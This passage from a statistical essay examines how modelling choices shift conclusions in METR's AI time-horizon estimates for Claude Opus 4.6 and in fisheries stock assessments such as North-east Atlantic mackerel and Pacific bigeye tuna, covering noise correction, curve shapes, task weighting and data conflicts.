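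The research problems account for almost all of that drop. Opus 4.6 passed three of them in every run and a fourth in 86% of runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed the same four in 0% to 50% of runs. The suite has few other tasks this long, so removing five on which Opus 4.6 did very well takes away much of the evidence for a long horizon.

Whether 7 hours 11 minutes is the better estimate depends on why Opus 4.6 did so well. If it had seen the problems in training, its scores would overstate its ability, and the private tasks would give the fairer figure. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task from the suite, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the system had memorised the research problems. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks of the same kind. Barry therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. If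 so, the scores are genuine and leaving them out discards good data.

Removing all 34 public tasks also changes two things at once, how many of the tasks the model may have seen in training and what kinds of task remain. An analyst could separate these effects by removing only the five research problems in one test and only the other 29 public tasks in another. If there were private research problems of the same type, scores on them would be even more informative.

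### Errors in the human times

All the horizons depend on the times METR assigns to its tasks, and some of the choices behind those times shift every task's time in the same direction. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions could change the horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, top engineers at AI companies would probably finish the tasks faster than the professionals METR hired, so using the engineers' times would shorten the horizons.

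Random errors have a less obvious effect. They probably make the tasks listed as longest look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if its error was upwards. To measure these errors, METR compared different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with times it measured later. About 80% of individual human times were within a factor of 3 of the estimated true length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4.

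The simplest check is to cap task lengths. Barry set every task longer than 8 hours to exactly 8 hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by 10 to 15%. A drop was expected, because shortening tasks almost always shortens horizons. The more useful result is that some horizons stayed above 8 hours even though no task was now longer than that, so they cannot be due only to a few tasks with badly overestimated lengths. The cap does not correct errors below 8 hours, such as a two-hour task that METR has listed as six hours.

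SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, deals with errors at every length. The statisticians John Cook and Leonard Stefanski introduced it in 1992. It works by making the data worse in order to learn what noise does to the result. Barry's version has five steps:

1. Estimate the noise already in the task lengths. On a natural-logarithm scale, the standard deviation is 0.78 for a single human time and 1.05 for an expert's estimate. Averaging n human times divides their variance by n.
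2. Add more noise. Multiply each length by a random factor whose variance, on the same scale, is λ times the variance from step 1. At λ = 1 the total variance is twice the original. Barry created 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ.
3. Refit the logistic curve to each dataset and record the horizon.
4. Fit a trend to the horizons as λ grows. Barry used H(λ) = H(0) × e^(kλ), where H(0) is the horizon from the original data.
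5. Extend the trend back to λ = −1. The total noise is (1 + λ) times the original, so this is the point where the noise should be zero.

Suppose k is 0.36. Doubling the noise variance then multiplies the horizon by e^0.36, or 1.43. Removing the noise divides the horizon by the same number, which reduces it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 8 hours 22 minutes.

Noise raises the horizon of a strong AI system partly because it weakens the measured link between task length and success. This flattens the fitted curve, which raises h in the way the penalty did. Barry estimates that correcting for noise would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40% on average with the standard curve, to between about 7 and 9 hours. The correction should perhaps raise the 80% horizons of recent AI systems by about 20%. Noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5.

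### How far to trust SIMEX

The weak point of SIMEX is its last step, because the analyst has no data with less noise than the original. The trend also varied widely between simulated datasets. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the middle 95% of results for Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Barry could not rule out a true correction between zero and 60%.

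The answer also depends on the shape of the trend. Continuing the example with k = 0.36, the average horizon would be 1.43 times the original at λ = 1 and 2.05 times at λ = 2. Three trends fitted to those values and the starting point give very different corrections:

| Trend fitted to the same three points | Horizon at zero noise | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 h 18 min | −56% |
| Exponential | 8 h 22 min | −30% |
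| Quadratic | 9 h 2 min | −25% |

An analyst could reject the straight line because it visibly misses the points. The exponential and the quadratic both pass through all three points, so an analyst would need more noise levels or a theoretical argument to choose between them. According to *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026), statisticians know the right form for simple linear regression, but usually not for other problems. Stefanski and Cook (1993) are more optimistic in *Simulation-Extrapolation* and report that one of a few simple forms is generally good enough in practice. They add that a quadratic trend tends to correct too little.

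SIMEX can correct poorly even when the size of the measurement error is known. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, tested it on simulated medical data, where they knew both the right answer and the size of the error. SIMEX had a median bias of −19%, and its 95% confidence intervals typically contained the right answer only 85% of the time. Another method, regression calibration, had a median bias of 0.8%. These figures do not carry over to time horizons, because Nab and Groenwold were estimating the strength of an association rather than the point where a curve crosses 50%. They are still a good reason to test SIMEX on simulated tasks with known lengths before relying on it.

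METR has little data on how far off experts' estimates are for long tasks, because measuring the error requires both an estimate and a human timing, and few of its long tasks have a human timing. Barry's figure of 1.05 therefore assumes that experts misjudge a 20-hour task by about the same factor as they misjudge the mostly shorter tasks that METR could check. SIMEX also corrects only for independent errors, not for errors that all go in the same direction.

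### The changes compared

The table orders the single changes by their largest effect on the 50% horizon. Times marked "about" are calculated from METR's percentages. The figures for other curves, the penalty and the cap are for recent AI systems in general, and Opus 4.6 is among the most sensitive of them.

| Single change | 50% horizon (base 11 h 59 min) | Change | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
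| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% | Lower for many recent systems |
| Remove noise in task lengths (SIMEX) | About 7 h 10 min to 9 h | −25% to −40% | Perhaps 20% higher |
| Fit another curve | As low as about 7 h 50 min | Up to −35% | Up to 100% higher |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed (diagnostic only) | 9 h | −25% | Almost doubled |
| Correct the slope penalty | Already in the base | Up to −20% | Higher |
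| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | About 10 h 10 min to 10 h 50 min | −10% to −15% | Little change |
| Remove the family weighting | Close to the base | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Drop the 66 shortest tasks | Close to the base | Under 10% | Under 10% |

With a hypothetical capability threshold of 10 hours, Opus 4.6 would be above the threshold in the base specification, and would stay above it with capped lengths or without the family weighting. Using only private tasks, applying the SIMEX correction, or using the lowest of the alternative curves would each put it below. With a threshold of 5 hours, it would be above in all of these cases. The choice of threshold therefore partly determines how much a conclusion depends on modelling choices.

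In METR's own analysis, Barry found that most reasonable variants lowered recent 50% horizons but kept them within the confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. For a 12-hour estimate, such an interval would run from 6 to 24 hours, which includes every horizon in the table.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the large shifts nearly all go the same way. Sampling error is as likely to make an estimate too low as too high, but these results suggest that the 12-hour figure is more likely to be too high. Two specifications fitted to the same runs are also affected by the same random selection of tasks, so the ratio of their horizons can be much more certain than either horizon alone. An analyst can check this by fitting both specifications to every bootstrap sample and recording the ratio each time. If the private-task horizon were lower in 98%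 of the samples, for example, the difference would be well established even though the two intervals overlapped.

Barry thinks that the choice of tasks matters more than any of these changes in analysis. The suite has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that are common at a given length strongly influence the results. Adding tasks narrowed the uncertainty. When METR enlarged its suite by a third and doubled the number of long tasks, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, the bootstrap redraws only tasks already in the suite, so it can't account for kinds of work that METR never included, and the true uncertainty from the choice of tasks is probably larger than the intervals show.

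### What single changes miss

One-at-a-time analysis can't detect interactions, which occur when the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, the two curves compared earlier share a 12-hour horizon but have slopes of 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose the base case is the steeper curve, read at a success rate of 50%. If the analyst changes only the slope, the horizon stays at 12 hours, and the slope appears not to matter. If the analyst changes only the success rate, to 80%, the horizon falls to 2 hours 7 minutes. Making both changes shortens the horizon by a further 44%, but an analyst who stopped testing the slope after the first run would miss this.

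Multiplying the effects of single changes can also overstate their combined effect, because some of them overlap. For example, using another curve and correcting for noise both partly undo the same excessive flattening. Multiplying the effects of private tasks (0.60), the lowest alternative curve (0.65) and a 30% noise correction (0.70) would cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to about 3 hours 16 minutes, but none of Barry's combined runs gave a figure close to that low.

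The method also leaves most of the possible settings untried. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof, which *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) repeats. Let each choice be a scale from 0 to 1, with the base at 0.5. Two choices form a square of possible settings, three form a cube, and ten form a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one choice at a time moves the setting from the centre straight towards the middle of a face, at most half a unit away, and never towards a corner. All the settings tried therefore lie inside a ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces.

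For k choices, the share of the cube that the ball fills is

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (for k = 10, Γ(6) = 5! = 120). The share is 79% for two choices, 52% for three and 16% for five. For ten it is π⁵/(1,024 × 120), or about 0.25%. Even that figure flatters the method, since the analyst tries settings only along ten lines through the ball, not throughout it.

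Many choices in an AI assessment are between discrete options, such as whether to count a cheating run as a failure. For these choices, it is simpler to measure coverage by counting combinations. With ten choices of two options each, one-at-a-time analysis covers 11 of 1,024 combinations, or about 1%. With three options each, it covers 21 of 59,049.

Testing such small shares of the combinations does no harm if the choices don't interact. An analyst could then predict all 1,024 results from eleven runs by multiplying the separate ratios. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis only where the analyst has shown that effects add up (for horizons, on a logarithmic scale), and changing one choice at a time can't show that. Saltelli's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular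 combination of inputs. An analyst who varied each input separately would miss that combination.

Analysts have understandable reasons for changing one choice at a time. Saltelli and colleagues point out that the analyst then knows what caused any difference, and that programs crash more often when many inputs change together. A less respectable reason they suggest is that varying everything at once may produce an inconveniently wide range of results. A simple first test is to make the two or three largest changes together and compare the result with the product of their separate ratios. If the two differ by much, the analyst can't use the table of single changes to predict the effects of combinations.

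## Weights: how much each task or data source counts

When an assessment combines several sources of evidence, the weight the analyst gives each one can by itself reverse the conclusion. Suppose a trawl survey implies that a fish stock is at 0.8 times its reference point, while a tagging study implies 1.3 times, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. Analysts usually weight each estimate by one over its squared standard error. Equal errors give equal weights, so the combined estimate is 1.05 and the stock counts as healthy.

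If the analyst decides the tagging study is twice as uncertain, with a standard error of 0.4, the weights become 1/0.04 = 25 for the survey and 1/0.16 = 6.25 for the tags. The survey now has 80% of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.90, which puts the stock below the line.

The verdict changes well before the tagging error doubles. The combined estimate equals 1 when the survey has 60% of the weight, which happens when the tagging error is about 0.245, 22% above the original figure. Scientists rarely know the error of a tagging study that precisely. If analysts report this break-even value, readers can debate whether the tagging error could plausibly be that large.

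### Francis's three principles

In a stock assessment, the weight on a measurement should reflect how far the analyst expects it to fall from the statistical model's prediction. Francis divides that distance into two parts. Observation error is the gap between the measurement and the truth, which scientists can often estimate from how they took the sample. Process error is the gap between the truth and the prediction, which arises because every statistical model simplifies. Typical values for trawl surveys are 22% for observation error and 20% for process error, which combine to √(0.22² + 0.20²), or about 30%. An analyst who left out process error would give such a survey nearly twice the weight it should have.

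His first principle is that other data should not stop the statistical model from fitting the abundance data well. Managers want to know how many fish there are and whether the number is rising, and surveys of abundance give direct evidence of both. Samples of the ages and lengths of caught fish give evidence only through assumptions that scientists know to be false, such as a natural death rate that is the same every year. But these samples contribute far more data points, so they can outweigh the surveys unless the analyst prevents it.

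The second principle is to allow for correlations when weighting age and length data. Fish from the same haul tend to be alike, so measuring hundreds of them yields much less information than measuring hundreds chosen at random. In 26 surveys of haddock on Georges Bank, off New England, the median survey was as informative about average length as a random sample of 21 fish, or 2.5% of the number measured. In a Chilean hake assessment, the analysts had treated each set of ages as a random sample of 150 fish. Allowing for correlations cut that number to between 10 and 69.

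Third, analysts who suspect that abundance data are unrepresentative should not respond by giving the data less weight. A survey that might have missed part of the stock either missed it or didn't, so halving the survey's weight produces an answer between the two possibilities, which is wrong in both cases and hides the doubt from managers. Francis would run one assessment with the survey and one without, and tell managers that only one is likely to be right.

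### When the sources conflict

Changing the weights matters most when the sources disagree. *Revisiting data weighting in fisheries stock assessment models* (Francis, 2017) describes two American reviews in which analysts replaced the existing weights on age and length data with ones that allowed for correlations. For rougheye rockfish, the estimate of the remaining stock fell from 63% to 45% of its unfished size, and the sustainable yield fell by around 30%. For Pacific sardine, the reviewers reweighted three alternative statistical models, and the new biomass estimates were 3.2, 0.38 and 0.71 times the old ones. In other assessments, equally large changes in weight have made little difference.

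Francis also withdrew his earlier claim that the estimate for New Zealand hake could fall anywhere between 42,000 and 80,000 tonnes depending on the weights. The claim assumed that each of the two datasets had a fixed best-fitting value, and that the estimate fell somewhere between those values depending on the weights. When he halved or doubled the assumed errors, the best-fitting values moved by up to 26,000 tonnes, and the overall estimate of about 45,000 tonnes moved by between −2,000 and +10,000 tonnes. An analyst therefore has to refit the statistical model under each set of weights, because interpolating between the separate fits can give the wrong range.

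In his view, a conflict between sources more often comes from a wrong assumption in the statistical model than from bad data. Before cod off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed in the early 1990s, the scientific survey and the fleet's catch rates showed very different trends. Both may have been accurate. The likely mistake was to assume that both were proportional to the number of fish, which no choice of weights would have fixed.

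Fisheries scientists disagree about what to do when data sources conflict. Francis reports that Lee and colleagues prefer fixing the faulty assumption to reducing the weight of the data that fit badly, while Punt and Hilborn recommend analysing conflicting sources separately and showing decision-makers each result. Francis agrees that analysts should first try to repair the statistical model, but notes that finding a conflict is much easier than finding its cause. He also objects to the term "down-weighting", because a weight can only be reduced relative to an earlier one, which may have been too high. He would set each weight to match the observed scatter, and reduce the weights of the age and length data below that level only as a last resort, if the model still fitted the abundance data poorly.

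The scatter can be far larger than sampling alone would produce. In nine of the ten New Zealand datasets that Francis examined, process error made up more than half of the total variance. One set of ages from the hoki fishery was as informative as 937 randomly chosen fish when only sampling error was counted, but only as informative as 20 when the misfit of the statistical model was included.

### Varying the weights for swordfish

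An analyst who can't settle the weights can try a range of them. Schirripa, Rosa and Hordyk (2021) did this for North Atlantic swordfish in *An Evaluation of Data Weighting for the ICCAT Northern Swordfish Management Strategy*, as part of a project to test fishing rules in simulation. They multiplied the weight on one data source by nine values from 0.05 to 20 while holding the other at 1, then swapped the two. The relevant result was the ratio of the spawning stock in 2017 to that in 1950, which was 0.31 in the base case.

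| Weight varied from 0.05 to 20 | Spawning stock in 2017 | Share of the 1950 level |
|---|---|---|
| On catch rates | −20.7% to +3.8% | −14.2% to +2.0% |
| On fish lengths | −1.0% to +4.3% | −0.6% to +3.3% |

The weight on catch rates mattered about four times as much as the weight on lengths. The stock was overfished in some runs and not in others.

The project team kept three of the nine catch-rate weights for its simulations: 0.05, 1 and 20. The largest drop, 14.2%, came at a weight of 0.1, and the largest rise at a weight of 2, though the team presumably expected the extreme weights to give the extreme results. The three weights it kept gave changes of −8.4%, 0 and −4.9%, which cover about half the range found across all nine. Analysts who want to keep only some of their runs should choose them by their results rather than their settings.

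The runs also show that the effect of two weights can depend on more than their ratio. Weighting catch rates at 1 and lengths at 0.05 gives the same ratio as weighting catch rates at 20 and lengths at 1, but the first raised the 2017 share by 3.1% and the second lowered it by 4.9%. The results would have been identical if only these two sources had affected the fit. Either something else in the statistical model also affected it, as the slope penalty did in METR's fits, or the fitting program failed to find the best fit.

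### The mackerel advice for 2019

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on how much fish to catch in the north-east Atlantic. Its *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and Division 9.a* advised a maximum mackerel catch of 318,403 tonnes for 2019, 42% below the previous year's advice and 68% below the estimated catch in 2018. In May 2019, ICES revised its advice at Norway's request. The new figure, in *Norway special request for revised 2019 advice on mackerel (Scomber scombrus)* (2019), was 770,358 tonnes, which was 142% higher, mainly because the assessment now used less of its tagging data.

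Scientists inject mackerel with electronic tags, release them, and later scan the catch at fish-processing factories. The fewer tags they find, the larger their estimate of the stock. If 10,000 tagged fish are alive and a scan of a million fish finds five tags, the stock is about 10,000 × 1,000,000 / 5, or 2 billion fish. If some tags have fallen out and the scan finds only four, the estimate rises to 2.5 billion, although the number of fish is the same.

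Nielsen, Campbell and colleagues (2019) explain in *Interbenchmark Workshop on the Assessment of Northeast Atlantic Mackerel (IBPNEAMac)* how an error of this kind could produce a false decline in estimated stock size. Tags recovered many years after release consistently implied a larger stock than tags recovered soon after. Late recoveries were available for fish released in 2011 and 2012 but not for recently released fish. The estimates for the early years were therefore too high compared with those for recent years, and the stock appeared to shrink.

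The tagging data also strongly influenced the result, largely because there were so many data points. Each one adds a term to the likelihood function that the fitting program maximises, and every year of scanning added recoveries of tagged fish from all the earlier releases. ICES's *Reviewing stock assessment methods for Northeast Atlantic mackerel* (2019) traces the problem to a single new year of tagging data, which changed how much each source affected the result.

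The workshop kept only fish released in 2013 or later, aged at least five at release, and recaptured within two years. Before 2013, too few factories scanned for tags. Few younger fish carried tags, and those that did probably hadn't mixed fully with the rest of the stock. These rules cut the tagging data from 208 points to 49, and the estimate of the 2018 spawning stock rose from just above 2 million tonnes to just under 4 million.

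The workshop made other changes too. It updated an index of young fish and let the statistical model fit catches of the youngest fish more loosely, which hardly altered the trend in spawning stock. It also raised the target fishing rate from 0.21 to 0.23 and lowered the trigger, the stock size below which ICES advises fishing at less than the target rate, from 2.57 to 2.50 million tonnes. The catch options that ICES published with its original advice make it possible to separate the effect of the fishing rate from the rest:

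| Stock estimate and fishing rate | Catch in 2019 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Old estimate, rate cut to 0.173 because the stock is below the trigger | 318,403 |
| Old estimate, full old target rate of 0.21 | 380,375 |
| Old estimate, new target rate of 0.23 | 413,049 |
| Revised advice | 770,358 |

The higher fishing rate accounts for about a fifth of the increase, and the larger stock estimate for most of the rest. When the stock is below the trigger, ICES cuts the fishing rate in proportion to the size of the stock, so a low stock estimate reduces the catch through both the number of fish and the rate.

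The scientists had discovered the imbalance between sources by removing one source at a time and refitting the statistical model. In the 2018 assessment, removing the tags changed the result far more than removing any survey. With the reduced set of tags, removing the egg survey had nearly the same effect as removing the tags, and removing the summer trawl survey changed the result by a similar amount in the opposite direction. AI assessors can run the same test by leaving out each task family or benchmark in turn.

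The workshop had specific reasons for excluding data, but another choice was also defensible. It had tried keeping more of the tags and estimating how many fell out. That model fitted acceptably, with an estimated loss of about 13% a year. The workshop rejected it because no experiment had shown that mackerel lose tags at that rate, and because the newest recaptures did not follow the pattern. This looks like an uncertain decision under Del Giudice and Gangestad's classification, so an analyst would show both results side by side.

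The workshop also justified deleting some of the tag data as a way to reduce their influence. An analyst should remove biased data or model the bias, but if data merely have too much influence, the analyst should assume a larger error for them. Francis describes a method for tagging data that measures how much more the recaptures vary than they would by chance and divides their log-likelihood by that factor, which was 2.7 in one New Zealand assessment. The external reviewers of the mackerel assessment accepted the exclusions as a pragmatic short-term solution and recommended double-tagging experiments, which can show directly how often fish lose their tags.

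The review also followed unwelcome advice, which is another reason for caution. According to an answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2019), the European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands responded to the original advice by agreeing a cut of only 20% and asking ICES to examine the tagging data. They set the catch at 653,438 tonnes, about twice what ICES had advised. ICES scientists had also recommended a review, and the external reviewers saw no strong political agendas at the workshop. Still, an organisation that re-examines its weights mainly after unwelcome results will correct the errors behind those results more often than the errors behind welcome ones. AI assessors face the same risk if a developer can request a review only when a system crosses a threshold.

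The mackerel data still conflicted after the revision. In its advice for 2021, ICES (2021) noted that the trawl survey had stayed high since 2013 while the egg survey had been low since 2016. As a result, both surveys had less influence on the assessment. Francis had warned that this can happen when the fitting program is allowed to set the weights on abundance data, because it can fit the data poorly and treat the mismatch as noise.

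### Repeated runs of one task

AI assessors face the haddock problem whenever they run a system several times on the same task. If the system either knows how to do the task or doesn't, most of the runs will agree, and the later ones add little. For n runs with a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single run. The runs therefore carry as much information as

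n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With eight runs and a correlation of 0.7, that is 8/5.9, or about 1.4. A thousand runs would still be worth only 1.43, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ.

This formula applies when the question is about tasks in general, as when estimating a time horizon. If the question is whether an AI system can break into one particular network, eight attempts on that network are eight separate pieces of evidence.

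An easy way to check for correlation between runs is to count how often they all have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian did this for each AI system's runs on each METR task and found that 83% of the sets were unanimous. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the fitted curves predict, about 60% would have been. Correlation can affect this count strongly. In a hypothetical set of tasks with six runs each and an average success rate of 50%, independent runs would all agree on only 3% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.7, and success rates that vary between tasks according to a beta distribution (a common choice for proportions), they would all agree on 66%.

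Treating correlated runs as independent makes a result look too precise. Six runs on each of 228 tasks make 1,368 runs, but if runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.7, they are equivalent to only about 304 independent runs, and the standard error would be too small by a factor of 2.1. METR largely avoids this because its fit doesn't give a task more weight for having more runs, and its bootstrap resamples whole tasks.

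Correlation between runs on the same task also affects how to spend a testing budget. At the same correlation, 1,200 runs give about as much information as 203 independent runs if the assessor makes eight runs on each of 150 tasks, and about as much as 706 if the assessor makes two runs on each of 600. But building a new task costs much more than repeating a run, so the best split between new tasks and repeat runs depends on what each costs.

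### Weighting tasks and families

Tasks from the same family are correlated, which is one reason to give each task in a large family less weight. The weights also determine which population of tasks the result describes. Nguyen and Fithian compare three schemes. Weighting every task equally gives the expected result on a task drawn at random from the suite. Weighting every family equally gives the expected result on a task drawn at random from a randomly chosen family. METR's square-root rule falls between these two. It is equivalent to choosing a family with probability proportional to the square root of its size and then drawing a task from it at random, and few readers would want to know the result for that population.

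The difference can decide a verdict. Take an invented suite with one family of 16 similar tasks, on which an AI system succeeds 25% of the time, and eight unrelated tasks, on which it succeeds 75% of the time:

| Weighting | Weight of the large family | Weight of the eight single tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 16 | 8 | 41.7% |
| Square root of family size | 4 | 8 | 58.3% |
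| Equal families | 1 | 8 | 69.4% |

If the threshold were 50%, the system would be below it under the first scheme and above it under the other two. The choice of weighting scheme matters much less in METR's actual suite, since removing the family weighting changed the horizons by under 10%.

The square-root rule makes more sense as a correction for correlation. By the formula above, a family of n tasks is worth √n independent tasks when the correlation within it is 1/(√n + 1). That is 0.33 for a family of four, 0.2 for a family of 16, and 0.09 for a family of 100. The rule therefore assumes that larger families are more varied, which an analyst can check for a given suite by estimating the correlation. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models estimates the family effects directly, so fitting it doesn't require the rule.

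When setting weights, assessors should consider separately how much information each task family contains and which population matters. They can use data to determine the first, but the second depends on the decision at hand, so results for different populations don't belong in a single range. If the concern is whether a system can carry out any of several kinds of attack, weighting families equally may be better than weighting tasks equally, because the number of tasks in a family often reflects only how easy they were to write.

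Some comparisons hold under every weighting scheme tested. Nguyen and Fithian scored their curve-fitting methods on tasks left out of the fit, using four measures of accuracy under each of the three schemes. Their two new methods had better average scores than the baseline in all 12 combinations, so disagreeing with their choice of weights is not a reason to reject that ranking.

Francis's first and third principles also apply to task suites. Long tasks are the most direct evidence for a long time horizon, but short ones are cheaper to write and can outnumber them. A few failures on short tasks can then shift a long horizon, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst following the first principle would check how well the curve fits the long tasks before trusting a long horizon. The third principle applies to public tasks that an AI system may have seen in training. Giving them half weight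 would produce a horizon that is wrong whether or not the system had seen them, so METR was right to calculate horizons with and without them.

### Composite scores

Weights matter in the same way when an assessor combines different tests into one score. Suppose system A scores 80 on a biology test and 40 on a cybersecurity test, while system B scores 55 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 57.5. If biology counts for 40% and cybersecurity for 60%, B leads by 58 to 56. B leads whenever the weight on biology is below about 44%.

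An average can also hide a danger in one field. If the biology threshold were 75, system A would have crossed it, but its composite score of 60 would not show this. To find out whether a system is dangerous in any field, an assessor should compare each score with the threshold for that field, or take the highest level of danger detected, as Bova and colleagues do.

Some composite scores have no visible weights. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one measure of an AI system's capability. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it relies on item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. The fit still gives some items more influence than others. In one common version, the probability that a system of ability θ succeeds on item i is

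pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − dᵢ))),

where dᵢ is the item's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply it separates weak systems from strong ones. The information that the item gives about θ is aᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). An item with a = 2 that a system passes half the time contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1. An item with a = 1 that it passes 98% of the time contributes about 0.02, or one-fiftieth as much.

The effective weights differ from one AI system to another, and they change as systems improve and old benchmarks become too easy. Choosing the benchmarks is also a weighting decision, because an index with five mathematics tests and one biology test will mostly measure mathematics. No published list gives these weights, so the practical check is to remove each benchmark in turn, refit the index, and see whether the ranking or the trend changes.

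### When a few results decide the outcome

Removing one item at a time can miss a conclusion that depends on several items together. The statistician Tamara Broderick and colleagues have studied how few data points an analyst would have to drop to overturn a result, including a ranking of AI systems. Trying every subset is impractical, since there are almost four million ways to drop four tasks from 100. A much quicker method is to estimate each data point's influence, add up the largest influences in the direction that would reverse the conclusion, and refit without those points to confirm.

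To estimate a point's influence, the analyst gives every point a weight of 1, lowers one weight slightly, and measures how fast the result changes. If ψᵢ is the rate at which the result rises with the weight of point i, dropping a set of points changes the result by roughly minus the sum of their ψᵢ. Because this is an approximation, it is essential to finish by refitting the model without the dropped points, especially for a curve with few tasks near the horizon.

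In a simple comparison of two AI systems, an analyst can find how many tasks would have to be dropped to reverse the result just by counting. Suppose the systems attempt 10,000 tasks and differ on 2,000 of them, with system A alone passing 1,060 and system B alone passing 940. The standard error is about 45 (√2,000), so A's lead of 120 is 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. But dropping 121 of the tasks that only A passed, or 1.2% of the total, would put B ahead. A larger suite with the same proportions would make the lead more statistically certain, but an analyst could still reverse it by dropping 1.2% of the tasks.

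Such a result identifies the tasks to inspect first. It doesn't mean that A's lead is false, because nobody would drop those particular tasks without a reason. But if most of the 121 come from one family, or have a scoring flaw that A exploited, the lead depends on a choice that another analyst could reasonably have made differently. In METR's suite, the five research problems that lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon so much deserve a closer look than any weighting rule for the other 223 tasks.

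## Curve shapes and fixed parameters

Some parts of an assessment rest on almost no evidence, so reweighting the evidence does little to test them. An analyst may extend a fitted curve past the last observation, where other shapes that fit the data equally well could give different values. The analyst may also need a constant that the data can't supply, such as the natural death rate of fish in a fisheries assessment, and take a fixed value from elsewhere. In both cases, the conclusion depends partly on an assumption.

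### How big a bigeye tuna grows

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) treats a tuna stock as overfished when its spawning stock falls below 20% of what it would be without fishing. The 2014 assessment put bigeye tuna at 16%, and the 2017 assessment put it at 32%, according to the Pacific Community (2017), whose scientists carry out the assessments. The stock's assessed status changed from overfished to healthy, and much of the change came from a new estimate of the length of old bigeye.

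The 2014 assessment of bigeye tuna assumed that the oldest fish average 184 cm, in line with studies from the eastern Pacific. Fewer than one in a thousand bigeye caught on longlines in the western and central Pacific were longer than that, even in the first years of the fishery. Scientists then estimated ages from otoliths, small ear bones that add growth rings, and found that the oldest fish average only about 150 cm.

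An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that without fishing, six of every 100 fish on the longlines would be at least ten years old. If these old fish average 184 cm, half of them are longer than that, so three of every 100 fish caught should be old fish longer than 184 cm. The actual figure is at most 0.1, which the statistical model can match only if fishing kills about 29 of every 30 fish before they reach that age. If old fish instead average 152 cm, with a standard deviation of 15 cm, only 1.6% of them exceed 184 cm, and the expected figure is 0.1 in 100 even with no fishing. The contrast is less extreme in the real assessment, which also fits catch rates, tags and much other data.

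McKechnie, Pilling and Hampton (2017), in *Stock assessment of bigeye tuna in the western and central Pacific Ocean*, report that model specifications with either growth curve fitted the data reasonably well. With the old curve, the fit depended partly on the assumption that longlines miss the largest fish. McKechnie and colleagues doubted this assumption because the same pattern appeared in nearly all the longline fisheries, including those in regions with less deep water where large fish could avoid the lines.

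The assessment also moved the line between tropical and northern waters from 20°N to 10°N in half of its 72 specifications, because tagging had shown that young bigeye mostly stay within 10 degrees of the equator. This assigned more of the stock to the lightly fished north. Each row of the table covers 18 specifications, and fishing pressure is relative to the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

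| Growth curve | Regional boundary | Spawning stock, share of unfished level: median (range) | Fishing pressure: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 38% (32–42%) | 0.65 |
| New | Old | 28% (24–33%) | 0.88 |
| Old | New | 23% (18–26%) | 1.06 |
| Old | Old | 12% (8–17%) | 1.43 |

The new growth curve raises the median by 15 or 16 percentage points, and the new boundary raises it by 10 or 11. Either change alone lifts the median above the 20% limit, which reverses the verdict that the stock was overfished. The growth curve mattered more for the verdict on fishing pressure, where the median falls below 1 only with the new curve. A technical revision can also make a stock look worse, as happened when scientists redrew the regions for the 2005 assessment and shifted fish towards the heavily fished equator.

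WCPFC's scientific committee kept all 72 specifications but gave those with the new growth curve three times as much weight as those with the old one. With equal weights, the median would have been 25% instead of 32%. The Pacific Community reports that 16% of the weighted results fell below the limit, which implies that 23 of the 36 specifications with the old curve did, and none with the new curve. With equal weights, 32% of the results would have fallen below the limit.

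The better remedy was more data. The WCPFC committee had identified the lack of age data as a key uncertainty in 2008, but it took until 2017 to collect and analyse enough otoliths. Even then, few came from the largest fish, whose ages mattered most. Vincent, Pilling and Hampton (2018), in *Incorporation of updated growth information within the 2017 WCPO bigeye stock assessment*, reran the assessment with a larger set of otoliths. The committee then dropped the old curve, leaving one growth option in the 2018 specifications. Its advice that year gave a 0% probability that the stock was below the limit.

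The 2023 assessment put the spawning stock at 35% of its unfished level, again with no chance of being below the limit. *Stock assessment of bigeye tuna in the western and central Pacific Ocean* (Kim, Teears and colleagues, 2026) put it at 27.7%, with an 18.6% chance of being below the limit. The results now depended most on natural mortality and on assumptions about tagged fish, and growth was no longer the main source of disagreement.

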